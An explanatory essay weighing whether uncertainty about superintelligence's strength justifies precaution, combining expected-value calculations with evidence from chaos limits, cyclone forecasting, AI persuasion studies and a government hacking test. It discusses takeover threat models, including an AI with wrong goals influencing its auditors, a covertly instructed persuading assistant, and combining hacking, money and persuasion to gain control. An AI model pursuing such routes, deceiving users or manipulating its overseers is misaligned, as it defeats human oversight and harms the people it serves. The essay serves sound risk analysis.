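# Whether Uncertainty About the Strength of Superintelligence Justifies Precaution

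## The argument and a first calculation

A superintelligence is an AI that clearly outperforms the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, and nobody knows how far its abilities would exceed ours or how much power over the world they would give it. Some people argue that this uncertainty is itself a reason for precaution. Precaution here means any step that people take, at some sacrifice, to lower a risk before they know it is real, from paying for research to banning a technology. The argument can succeed even if strong and dangerous systems are improbable, as long as their probability is high enough to justify the sacrifice.

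In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a short example of the argument. He had agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman was setting up after winning a Fields Medal and giving up mathematical research. Climate change had always worried Gowers more than AI, but he joined because the stakes were so high and he did not know how worried he ought to be. Relaying Tsimerman's case for involving mathematicians, Gowers calculates that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save over eight million lives in expectation.

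The figure of eight million is 0.1% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. It assumes that the risk falls by a tenth of a percentage point, as from 5% to 4.9%; removing a thousandth of a 5% risk would save only 410,000 lives in expectation. A fall from 30% to 29.9% saves as many lives in expectation as a fall from 1% to 0.9%, so Gowers can do the calculation without settling how likely extinction is. But if the risk is one in a million, nobody can cut it by a tenth of a percentage point, because the whole risk is smaller than that. Somebody still has to show that the risk is large enough to be worth cutting, and the argument from uncertainty is an attempt to show this without knowing how strong a superintelligence would be.

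### Strength, credence and expected value

Strength is how far a superintelligence exceeds humans and how much power over the world this gives it. A system can far exceed humans without gaining much power. For example, it might reason better than every living chemist and still have to wait for a laboratory to run its reactions. A weak superintelligence is one that beats humans at cognitive tasks but could not overpower them.

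Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, treat machine intelligence as a continuum. They think AI is unlikely to stop at the human level, but they insist that a system far above it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit any mind. They set a high bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine that only beat the best individual in every field would be superintelligent under the definition above but not under theirs. People who disagree about whether superintelligence could be weak may therefore be using different bars, since a high enough bar leaves little room for weak systems.

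Strength is hard to forecast partly because nobody knows how much AI's abilities will improve with more computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, bigger budgets and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down). Ability will grow exponentially if it rises in proportion to compute, but progress will be slow if each equal gain takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Genewein and colleagues expect the level at which progress flattens out to remain hard to predict. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues for the weak end of the range, on the grounds that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in real-world domains.

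Some critics doubt that anyone can reason about superintelligence at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes one of them, Fearon, who asks how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. The paper replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare became a real risk anyway. This is a fair answer to anyone who takes "inconceivable" to mean "impossible", but it doesn't help us estimate how likely the inconceivable thing is. A simpler answer is that the definition concerns results, which people can judge without understanding how they are achieved. For example, patients who know nothing about surgery can still pick out the surgeon whose patients live. Fearon's question still has some force later, when someone has to put a number on what a superintelligence could do.

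Those numbers are credences, the probabilities a person assigns to claims given what they know. They cannot be frequencies, because there are no past superintelligences to count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, decision theorists often read probability as credence, though some prefer objective chances or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. The choice matters here because anyone can write down a credence about superintelligence, but it is much less clear whether the evidence warrants one credence over another. Deep uncertainty is the state in which the evidence does not determine the probabilities, or even the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes cases where experts cannot agree on how the system works or how to value the results.

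The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Encyclopedia illustrates this with a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it is wet, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. Suppose instead that the walker is recovering from pneumonia and getting soaked is worth −90. The umbrella is then worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 5%, even if the walker will probably stay dry.

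Home insurance works on the same principle. PropertyCasualty360's *Strategies for a hassle free home insurance claim* (2024) cites Insurance Information Institute figures showing that about 88% of American homeowners have a policy and around 5% of those claim in a given year. Between 2018 and 2022, the average payout was $15,747 for property damage and $83,991 for fire and lightning. At a 5% claim rate, an average payout of $15,747 comes to about $790 per policy a year, and an insurer has to charge more than that to stay in business. The typical household therefore knowingly loses money on its insurance. Bernoulli explained in 1738 why people accept this. Each further dollar is worth less to a person the more they already have, so losing most of its savings hurts a family far more than in proportion to the dollars lost.

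The comparison with insurance is limited, however. Insurers set prices from the records of many houses, and no such records exist for superintelligence. Insurance also pays for rebuilding, which would be impossible after extinction, so a sprinkler system, which limits the damage, might be a better comparison. The insurance example supports only the point that people can sensibly pay to guard against something they do not expect to happen.

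### The premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out and evaluated a six-premise argument that building agents much more intelligent than humans will lead to existential catastrophe. The argument from uncertainty has a weaker conclusion. It uses "catastrophe" to mean human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future, and "conditional risk" to mean the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence has a given strength.

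1. There is a real chance that somebody will build a superintelligence within the period for which people now plan.
2. Nobody has grounds for near-certainty about its strength, so a reasonable person spreads their credence over a range that includes very strong systems.
3. At the strong end of that range, the conditional risk is substantial.
4. So the total risk of catastrophe is more than negligible.
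5. When a catastrophe has a more than negligible probability, people should take costly steps that lower it by enough to repay the cost.
6. At least one such step exists today.

Therefore people should take some precaution now, before anyone knows how strong a superintelligence would be.

Premise 2 turns ignorance into a reason to act, and it is easy to accept too quickly. Someone who doesn't know how strong a superintelligence would be might spread their credence over the possibilities, but they might instead conclude that no credences are worth having, in which case they haven't accepted what the later premises depend on. Premise 3 also needs separate support, because a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe might have harmless goals or be under its makers' control.

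Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make a more confident case in *The Problem*, first published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome of building it with anything like present methods is human extinction. A reader can find this badly overconfident and still face the argument from uncertainty. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence would be strong enough to take over, and a 50% chance that a strong one would have the wrong goals, has rejected MIRI's confidence but still gives the scenario MIRI fears a 25% chance.

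### The formula and an invented example

To get from premises 2 and 3 to premise 4, multiply the credence in each level of strength by the conditional risk at that level, then add up the results:

**total risk = Σ (probability of that strength × conditional risk)**

The Σ means that we add up over every level of strength. Decision theorists use the same kind of sum to evaluate any act whose result depends on an unknown state of the world. In Savage's version, each state determines the act's outcome. Lewis and others let a state determine only the probability of each outcome, and conditional risk is a probability of that kind.

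The numbers below are invented to show how the sum behaves and are not estimates. A "modest" superintelligence could do serious damage, but humans would almost always contain it. A "strong" one might win a contest with humanity, and an "overwhelming" one would win any such contest.

| Strength | Credence | Conditional risk | Adds to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| Modest | 30% | 1% | 0.3 points |
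| Strong | 25% | 10% | 2.5 points |
| Overwhelming | 15% | 40% | 6.0 points |
| **All levels** | **100%** | | **8.8%** |

No level in the table is probable on its own, and the two most likely get 30% each. The total risk is still 8.8%, and more than two thirds of it comes from the overwhelming level, which the person doing the sum gives about a one in seven chance. Someone who reasoned only from the middle of the range would assume a modest superintelligence and estimate the risk at 1%, when the total is almost nine times that.

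This also means that a few entries matter much more than the others. Halving the 40% lowers the total to 5.8%, while doubling the 1% changes it only slightly, to 9.1%. The 40% also has the least evidence behind it, because it covers the goals of a system that has not been built and the safeguards of the people who would build it.

The table also assumes that the superintelligence exists. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone builds one in the period, the risk over the period is 4.4%. Someone who doubts premise 1 can apply that discount separately, but should not count the same doubt again when estimating strength.

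Some object that superintelligence will turn out weak. The table below shows the effect of raising the credence in weakness while shrinking the credences in the other three levels proportionally. Those three levels have an average conditional risk of 8.8 / 70, or about 12.6%, so the total risk is about 12.6% of their combined credence. The last column uses Gowers's method to calculate the expected number of lives saved by a precaution that removes one hundredth of the risk, assuming every catastrophe is an extinction.

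| Credence that superintelligence is weak | Total risk | Expected lives saved by removing a hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.8% | 7.2 million |
| 60% | 5.0% | 4.1 million |
| 90% | 1.3% | 1.0 million |
| 99% | 0.13% | 100,000 |

A person who is 90% sure that superintelligence will be weak still faces a risk above 1%. To bring the total down to one in a million through this confidence alone, they would have to be 99.9992% sure. The risk shrinks only in proportion to the probability that superintelligence won't be weak. Good evidence that it will probably be weak is therefore a reason to spend less on precaution, but not a reason to spend nothing unless the evidence is close to proof.

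A sceptic should object to the phrase "in step". Evidence that intelligence runs into diminishing returns would presumably lower the credence in the overwhelming level most and hardly affect the credence in the modest one. Suppose the credence in weakness rises to 60% and the other 40% all goes to modest. The total risk is then 0.4%, compared with 5% in the table for the same credence in weakness, because no credence is left for the overwhelming level. The table's zero for weak systems, however, understates the risk. A superintelligence that could not overpower anyone might still help some group of humans build a terrible weapon. If the conditional risk at the weak level is 0.1%, a person who is 99% sure of weakness has a total risk of about 0.22%, nearly double the figure in the table.

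### Probabilities, the rule and the remedy

People who argue about this often dispute three questions at once: whether the probabilities are right, whether expected value is the right rule for acting on them, and which precaution follows. They can mistake an answer to one question for an answer to all three.

Estimates of the risk differ enormously. *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the probability of doom at only a few percent and still concludes that people must do more. One commenter on the post puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in ten million. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The last two figures differ by a factor of a million, which is the difference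 between about 820 expected deaths and 820 million. Two people that far apart need to find out why their estimates differ, and a better decision theory won't tell them. The commenter starts from the lifespan of a typical mammal species, around a million years, which suggests a risk of one in 100,000 per decade, and then goes a hundred times lower. But no mammal in that record was building something meant to be more intelligent than itself, so the record provides very little evidence about whether premise 3, which the other side relies on, is true.

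Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also argues about probability. He tells readers not to worry about one scenario, human extinction within about five years, but says that AI poses many real risks. This position doesn't commit him to ignoring a 10% chance of extinction if he believed there was one. His date is also closer than the Anthropic researcher's, so part of their apparent disagreement may be due to the different time frames.

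One objection to the rule would apply even if everyone agreed on the numbers. In Stanford CIS's *Can We Properly Prepare For The Risks Of Superintelligent AI?*, Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University considers a catastrophe that would affect everyone and has a probability of 0.000001 percent. He says the huge stakes will "break the formula every time", and the calculation may mislead. His worry is about fanaticism, which in decision theory means letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide what to do. The worry is serious, but his number does not quite lead to it. At 0.000001 percent, the expected loss among people now alive is about 82 lives, which would not justify drastic changes to the world. Such tiny probabilities dominate the calculation only when the stakes include vast numbers of future people, or something else with no obvious limit. The probabilities in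 the invented example are also far higher than Lin's. Even someone who is 99% sure that superintelligence would be weak faces a risk more than a hundred thousand times larger than his.

There are other reasons to doubt the rule. One standard defence of expected value is that it works well over many repetitions, as it does for an insurer with many policies. But humanity will not face the arrival of superintelligence often enough for gains and losses to average out. The remaining defence is a family of theorems showing that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected value. These theorems also apply to single choices, but they have problems of their own. Savage's theorem assumes that for every outcome, some act would bring it about in every possible state of the world. Critics have asked whether any act could bring total bliss for everyone even in a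 state where a meteor has wiped out the human race. The assumption looks weakest in just the sort of case at issue here. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rival theories, still calls expected utility the prevailing view, but lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities are the most pressing challenge for superintelligence, because they are what people have to work with under deep uncertainty.

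Someone can accept the 8.8% figure and expected-value reasoning and still oppose a ban on advanced AI, because a ban might do more harm than good or might not work. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends an argument much like the one above in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, and says in a footnote that there is a lot of room for disagreement about what form the response should take. A commenter on the same post, which also appears under the title *The basic argument for AI safety*, objects that the risk isn't neglected, because AI companies and some governments take it seriously and a great deal of money already goes into safety research. If that is true, it lowers the value of the next dollar for such research, but it doesn't change the size of the risk and has little bearing on other kinds of measures, such as a treaty. Gowers reports that Tsimerman readily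 admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, especially in the short term. A treaty would also cost far more than an advisory panel of mathematicians. A figure for total risk is not enough to choose between them, because the choice also depends on how much of the risk each would remove and how much each would cost.

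## Chess, weather, persuasion and hacking as evidence on strength

More than two thirds of the risk in the invented example came from a 15% credence in overwhelming strength, and no evidence supported that number. Anyone who wants to use the argument seriously needs a reason to choose 15% rather than 2% or 50%, and for now that reason has to come from indirect evidence.

Some of this evidence sets upper bounds on strength, because no intelligence can do what physics makes impossible. Other evidence sets lower bounds, because a superintelligence could presumably do whatever a machine has already done. Between these bounds people have to use judgment, which they can check with arithmetic. A new result, however impressive, should shift credence between two levels of strength only if it is likelier at one level than at the other. If a person gives 30% to superintelligence being weak, and then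 learns something that was twice as likely if superintelligence is stronger, their credence in weakness should fall to 0.3 / (0.3 + 2 × 0.7), or about 18%.

### Pinball, experiments and the rules of chess

The clearest upper bound comes from chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny differences until nobody can predict them. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, calculated how far ahead any intelligence could predict a ball bouncing among three round disks. He made the problem as easy as he could, with a flat, frictionless board and perfect bounces. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, with 5 cm gaps between them.

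The disks are curved, so two balls that arrive slightly apart strike surfaces with slightly different tilts. Reflection doubles the difference in angle, and the two paths then spread apart on the way to the next disk. If R is the radius of a disk and L is the gap between disks, each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by at least 2L/R, which here is 5, so N bounces multiply it by at least 5ᴺ. After twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. No one can place the ball much more precisely than the width of an atom because of quantum mechanics, and Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than twelve bounces.

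By the same formula, a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and making the launch a million times more precise adds only eight or nine more. In systems like this, a vast advantage in measurement and computing gives only a modest advantage in prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe limits other than chaos. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. This took more than two decades because mistakes on the road hurt people, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new knowledge about drugs or economic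 policy to come slowly too, because it requires experiments on people that societies won't let anyone speed up at will. Materials also impose delays, since concrete takes the same time to set however intelligent the builder is.

Chess is the usual example of machines surpassing humans, but it also shows a limit to what skill can achieve. An engine that beats every grandmaster is still bound by the rules, and it will lose if it starts with a lone king against a competent player's king and queen. Narayanan and Kapoor think games give people the wrong intuitions for another reason. Fast calculation matters so much in chess that machines dominate it, and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the engine. They believe few real-world tasks are like this.

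These limits are all real, but whether they protect anyone depends on how high they are. A limit far above human ability would still leave plenty of room for a machine to overpower us.

### Headroom, control and rivals

Heninger's proof covers a pinball table, and nobody has a comparable proof for persuading a committee, breaking into a network or designing a virus. AI Impacts accepts on its wiki that humans would probably be at a serious disadvantage if they were far from the limit of what is possible in many important skills. The argument from chaos therefore also depends on the claim that humans are already close to that limit in the skills that matter.

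*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, the argument from chaos seems to rule out human planning as well, yet humans plan successfully all the time. Anyone who uses chaos to rule out a powerful superintelligence has to claim that humans have already found nearly all the regularity in the world, without implying that human science is about to stop. The post finds no principled reason to assume that little regularity is left to find. This is a good reply to anyone confident that superintelligence would be weak, but there is also no principled reason to assume that a great deal is left, at least of the kind that helps in a struggle for power.

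Acting on a system can also take the place of predicting it. Heninger observes that professional pinball players do not try to predict the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that reliably returns it. He takes this as a sign of how firmly chaos limits skill, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually looks like this. On the question of power, the commenter has the stronger argument. The theorem does not protect weaker players, because the professional beats them by a huge margin without predicting twelve bounces.

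People may be like the pinball in this respect. AI Impacts considers whether the human brain amplifies microscopic noise enough to make behaviour unpredictable, and allows that people might be controllable even if it does. A con artist, for example, doesn't need to know a victim's next sentence. But control usually requires continuing contact. In the LessWrong post's example, a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically until rapid vibration forces it upright, and it stays there only while the vibration lasts. A system that can reach its target only occasionally has much less control, and one of the persuasion experiments below is relevant to this limit.

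The last reply, which both sides can use, is that the outcome of a struggle for power depends on a system's capability relative to whoever is trying to stop it, rather than on its absolute capability. A slight edge over everyone else can be enough to win, but even an enormous ability helps little if the other side has it too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the right comparison is between an AI and people who have AI to help them. They hold that human power comes from tools, and that modern humans would already count as superintelligent compared with their pre-technological ancestors.

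Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a small example. The founder of a forecasting company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Alexander estimated that such systems were then only about as good as the best human forecasters, but they could research hundreds of bets a week. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were competing for the rest, so its advantage had shrunk even though its forecasting was no worse.

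But rivals do not always catch up in time. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models anyone can download trail the leading closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Even four months may be a long time if one side can do great damage in a week. AI also helps defenders only if it does what they ask. If the same training methods give every company's system the wrong goals, having many rival AIs would not obviously protect humans.

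### Weather

Weather forecasting is a good test of whether humans have already found all the predictable patterns in a field. Weather is chaotic, and nobody can forecast it in detail more than about two weeks ahead. Meteorologists have also worked on forecasting for generations with large computers, so if humans are close to the limit of what is possible in any field, they should be close to it in this one.

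Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), published in August alongside a paper in *Nature*, describes a model for forecasting tropical cyclones. The researchers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms, then compared it with the leading models on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts of a storm's track, strength and wind structure were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that would have taken about ten years at the usual rate of progress.

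The model's method matters more here than the size of the gain. DeepMind's model predicts a storm's strength well from data on a grid of 28 km squares, a hundred times coarser than traditional models use, and a version with 111 km squares also does well. Forecasters had thought fine spatial detail was the main requirement. Google DeepMind calls the result surprising and says nobody fully understands it yet. The model found a regularity that humans had missed in data they already had, which is direct evidence that experts in a mature field need not be close to the limit of what is possible.

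The weather model is also evidence for the ceiling. A decade's worth of progress added one day to the forecast, roughly as the pinball formula implies. The model deals with chaos partly by producing many possible futures for each storm instead of a single forecast. It now produces 1,000, up from 50 the year before, and forecasters estimate the odds from the spread.

DeepMind's model can help forecast a hurricane but cannot control one. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in 2025, the model helped the US National Hurricane Center forecast the storm's rapid strengthening and landfall, and people there used the warning to prepare. DeepMind has since made the model free to download, so it gives no one much advantage over others. This is good evidence that machines can add more than a little to expert prediction, but very little evidence that better prediction brings control over the world.

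### Persuasion

Persuasion is closer to power than chess or weather forecasting, because an AI that could persuade people to act for it would not need a body to affect the physical world. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against increasingly skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the main experiments, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics,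 had eight paid hours for research, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

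During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the first two studies, no individual human did reliably better than the AI.

Unrestricted, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues then limited it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The limit cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. So the AI's advantage seems to have been how much it could write,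 an advantage it would mostly lose in speech. The result is narrower than "AI is more persuasive than people", but it still matters because people now conduct a great deal of their business in text.

The AI also did better than human persuaders at raising money. In a final study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But about ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's 12.9-point shift had shrunk to 1.9 points among the people the researchers could reach again. Four and a half months after the donation study, they could detect no effect on a new decision to give.

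All of these listeners had agreed to a conversation in which somebody would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group used the ordinary assistant, and a third did the same but then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

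The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points and the covert argument by 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

One problem was that only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic after five weeks. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the platform, 40% never saw a mention. The effect was also small among people who did receive the argument. Velez and colleagues estimate it at about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is much weaker than a sustained argument. People still noticed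 the remarks. The covert group rated the assistant as somewhat more biased and was less willing to recommend it.

The experiment gave existing models a cautious instruction. They raised the subject at most once in a conversation and had no special training in persuasion. A superintelligence could choose its moments better, but it would still have to get people's attention before its skill at argument could have any effect. The two experiments are consistent on this point, since an AI can be much better than elite debaters inside a conversation and still have very little influence over a population.

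A takeover might not require influence over a population. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with the wrong goals might try to influence the people who audit it. These auditors may spend hours a day reading the system's text, the setting where AI did best. But they would also be trained and suspicious, with a great deal to lose, and neither experiment included people like that.

### Hacking

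Hacking is the domain where cognitive ability turns into power in the fewest steps, because a successful intruder gains control of a system without needing anyone's agreement, a laboratory or a factory.

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network and its hardest test network so far. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building it with a security firm and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a weak path for an attacker to find, but according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the builders of this one deliberately left no way in.

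OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the network in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, so the network was not simply easy. Constantin reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen in its test networks before. The institute's chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". In April, the best model completed a much weaker network in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute reported at the time.

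The conditions of the test favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, and that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company may have staff who notice strange activity and shut machines down, and those staff increasingly have AI of their own. The institute also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, which matters a great deal for what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra but much less for how strong the system is. Other tests show that the models still have limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra a set of attacks on real software and hardware, and the model completed 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

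Even with these reservations, Zero Energy weakens the comparison with chess. A chess engine obeys the rules because the rules are complete and the program can send only legal moves. The rules of a computer network are whatever its software permits, which can differ from what its designers believe. Competent people designed this network with no intended way in, and other competent people checked it, but two models still found a way in. Anyone who relies on a superintelligence staying within the rules has to know what those rules are, and with software people often don't.

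### Two predictions from "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that some tasks, including forecasting and persuasion, have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance plays so large a part that nobody can do much better than skilled humans already do. In April 2025 they made this view testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

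*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their empirical predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For persuasion, this claim is too strong. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, which people can change without giving anything up, and gifts of up to £1 to a popular charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. Nobody in the 2026 experiments talked a listener into doing something dangerous or ruinous. The persuasion prediction as they wrote it has therefore not been falsified, largely because nobody has tested it.

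Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for their claim has held up less well than the claim itself. If skilled humans were close to the limit of persuasion, the AI should not have beaten elite debaters by an average of more than 4 points when the debaters averaged only 8 to 10. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that the slowness of human thought was irrelevant in most areas, but in typed persuasion the AI's whole lead came from speed and volume. They could fairly answer that the debaters had no AI to help them. A canvasser who pasted in a chatbot's replies would presumably have done as well as the chatbot, though it's unclear what the canvasser would be adding.

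Their prediction about forecasting had held up better when Alexander examined it in the summer of 2026. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on most things, but he had found no decisive refutation. In the spring tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. Extending the trend, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31, against 36 for Metaculus's professional forecasters, and were gaining around 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would match the professionals in about six months.

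AI matching the best humans would not settle the matter, because both sides expect that and disagree about what happens afterwards. If scores level off there, that would suggest a ceiling close to human skill, but if they keep climbing, the case for a low ceiling loses one of its two chosen examples. Alexander expected a decisive answer within two years. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects self-improving AI to make all such claims about what AI cannot do irrelevant. That can't be right for every task, since no amount of self-improvement would move the limit on the pinball table. People can find out by measuring whether elections are more like pinball or more like cyclones.

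### From separate domains to overall strength

These results rule out the simple argument that superintelligence would be weak because human experts are already near the limit of every skill worth having. Human experts were not near the limit in cyclone forecasting or typed persuasion. The results also rule out the assumption that superhuman skill automatically brings power, since a chatbot of a kind that easily changes minds in open argument barely changed anyone's views when it had to find its own opportunities to persuade.

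These results do much less to separate weak superintelligence from the stronger kinds. Even a weak one beats humans at cognitive tasks, so we would expect it to win arguments against debaters and forecast storms, and we would expect the same equally of an overwhelming one. By the rule of arithmetic at the start of this section, such results should hardly shift anyone's credence between the two. Zero Energy deserves more weight, because breaking into a network is a way of taking control from someone. It would deserve still more if alert defenders with an equally good AI had been protecting the network.

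It is also hard to combine estimates for separate domains into a single estimate of strength. Suppose, for illustration, that a future system has a 50% chance of being decisively better than its human opponents in each of three domains: hacking, persuasion and physical production. If the three chances are independent and the system needs all three advantages to take over, the probability that it has what it needs is 12.5%. If they are independent and any one advantage is enough, the probability is 87.5%. If a single underlying ability decides all three, the probability is 50% whether the system needs one advantage or all of them. These probabilities differ by up to a factor of seven even though the evidence about each domain is the same.

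A system's weakest domain may limit what it can do, since even a system that has broken into every computer in a country still depends on people to run the power stations. But success in one domain can also make up for failure in another. Stolen money can pay workers whom the system could never have persuaded, and those workers can run a laboratory. Someone who thinks a takeover requires a chain of necessary steps can reasonably lower their credence in overwhelming strength because of the weak results for covert persuasion, while someone who thinks one open route would be enough will focus more on Zero Energy. They may agree about every measurement and still disagree widely about how strong a superintelligence would be.

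## Cowen and Alexander on whether complete uncertainty is a reason for calm

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks it is a mistake to try to estimate what a superintelligence would do, because nobody can foresee the effects of a radically new technology. He argued this in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. The argument for precaution starts from the same ignorance, but Cowen concludes that people should go ahead with AI.

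### Printing, fire and distant futures

Cowen's main example is the printing press. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggests it contributed to Europe's wars of religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea this was coming. Fire would have looked even worse to a cautious observer, since it can obviously burn everything down. Yet Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would choose both.

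He concludes from such cases that people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but that no one is good at predicting its medium- or long-term effects. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He considers extinction a distant possibility, like every other future that anyone can describe, and gives little weight to the fact that it can be listed among them.

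Cowen also suggests on Marginal Revolution why intelligent people talk themselves into fear. Destruction is easier than creation and much easier to describe. It takes one sentence to say that everyone dies, but a very long book to say how jobs, laws and families would adjust to cheap intelligence. He therefore expects people who reason about the future from scratch to become more pessimistic the longer they go on.

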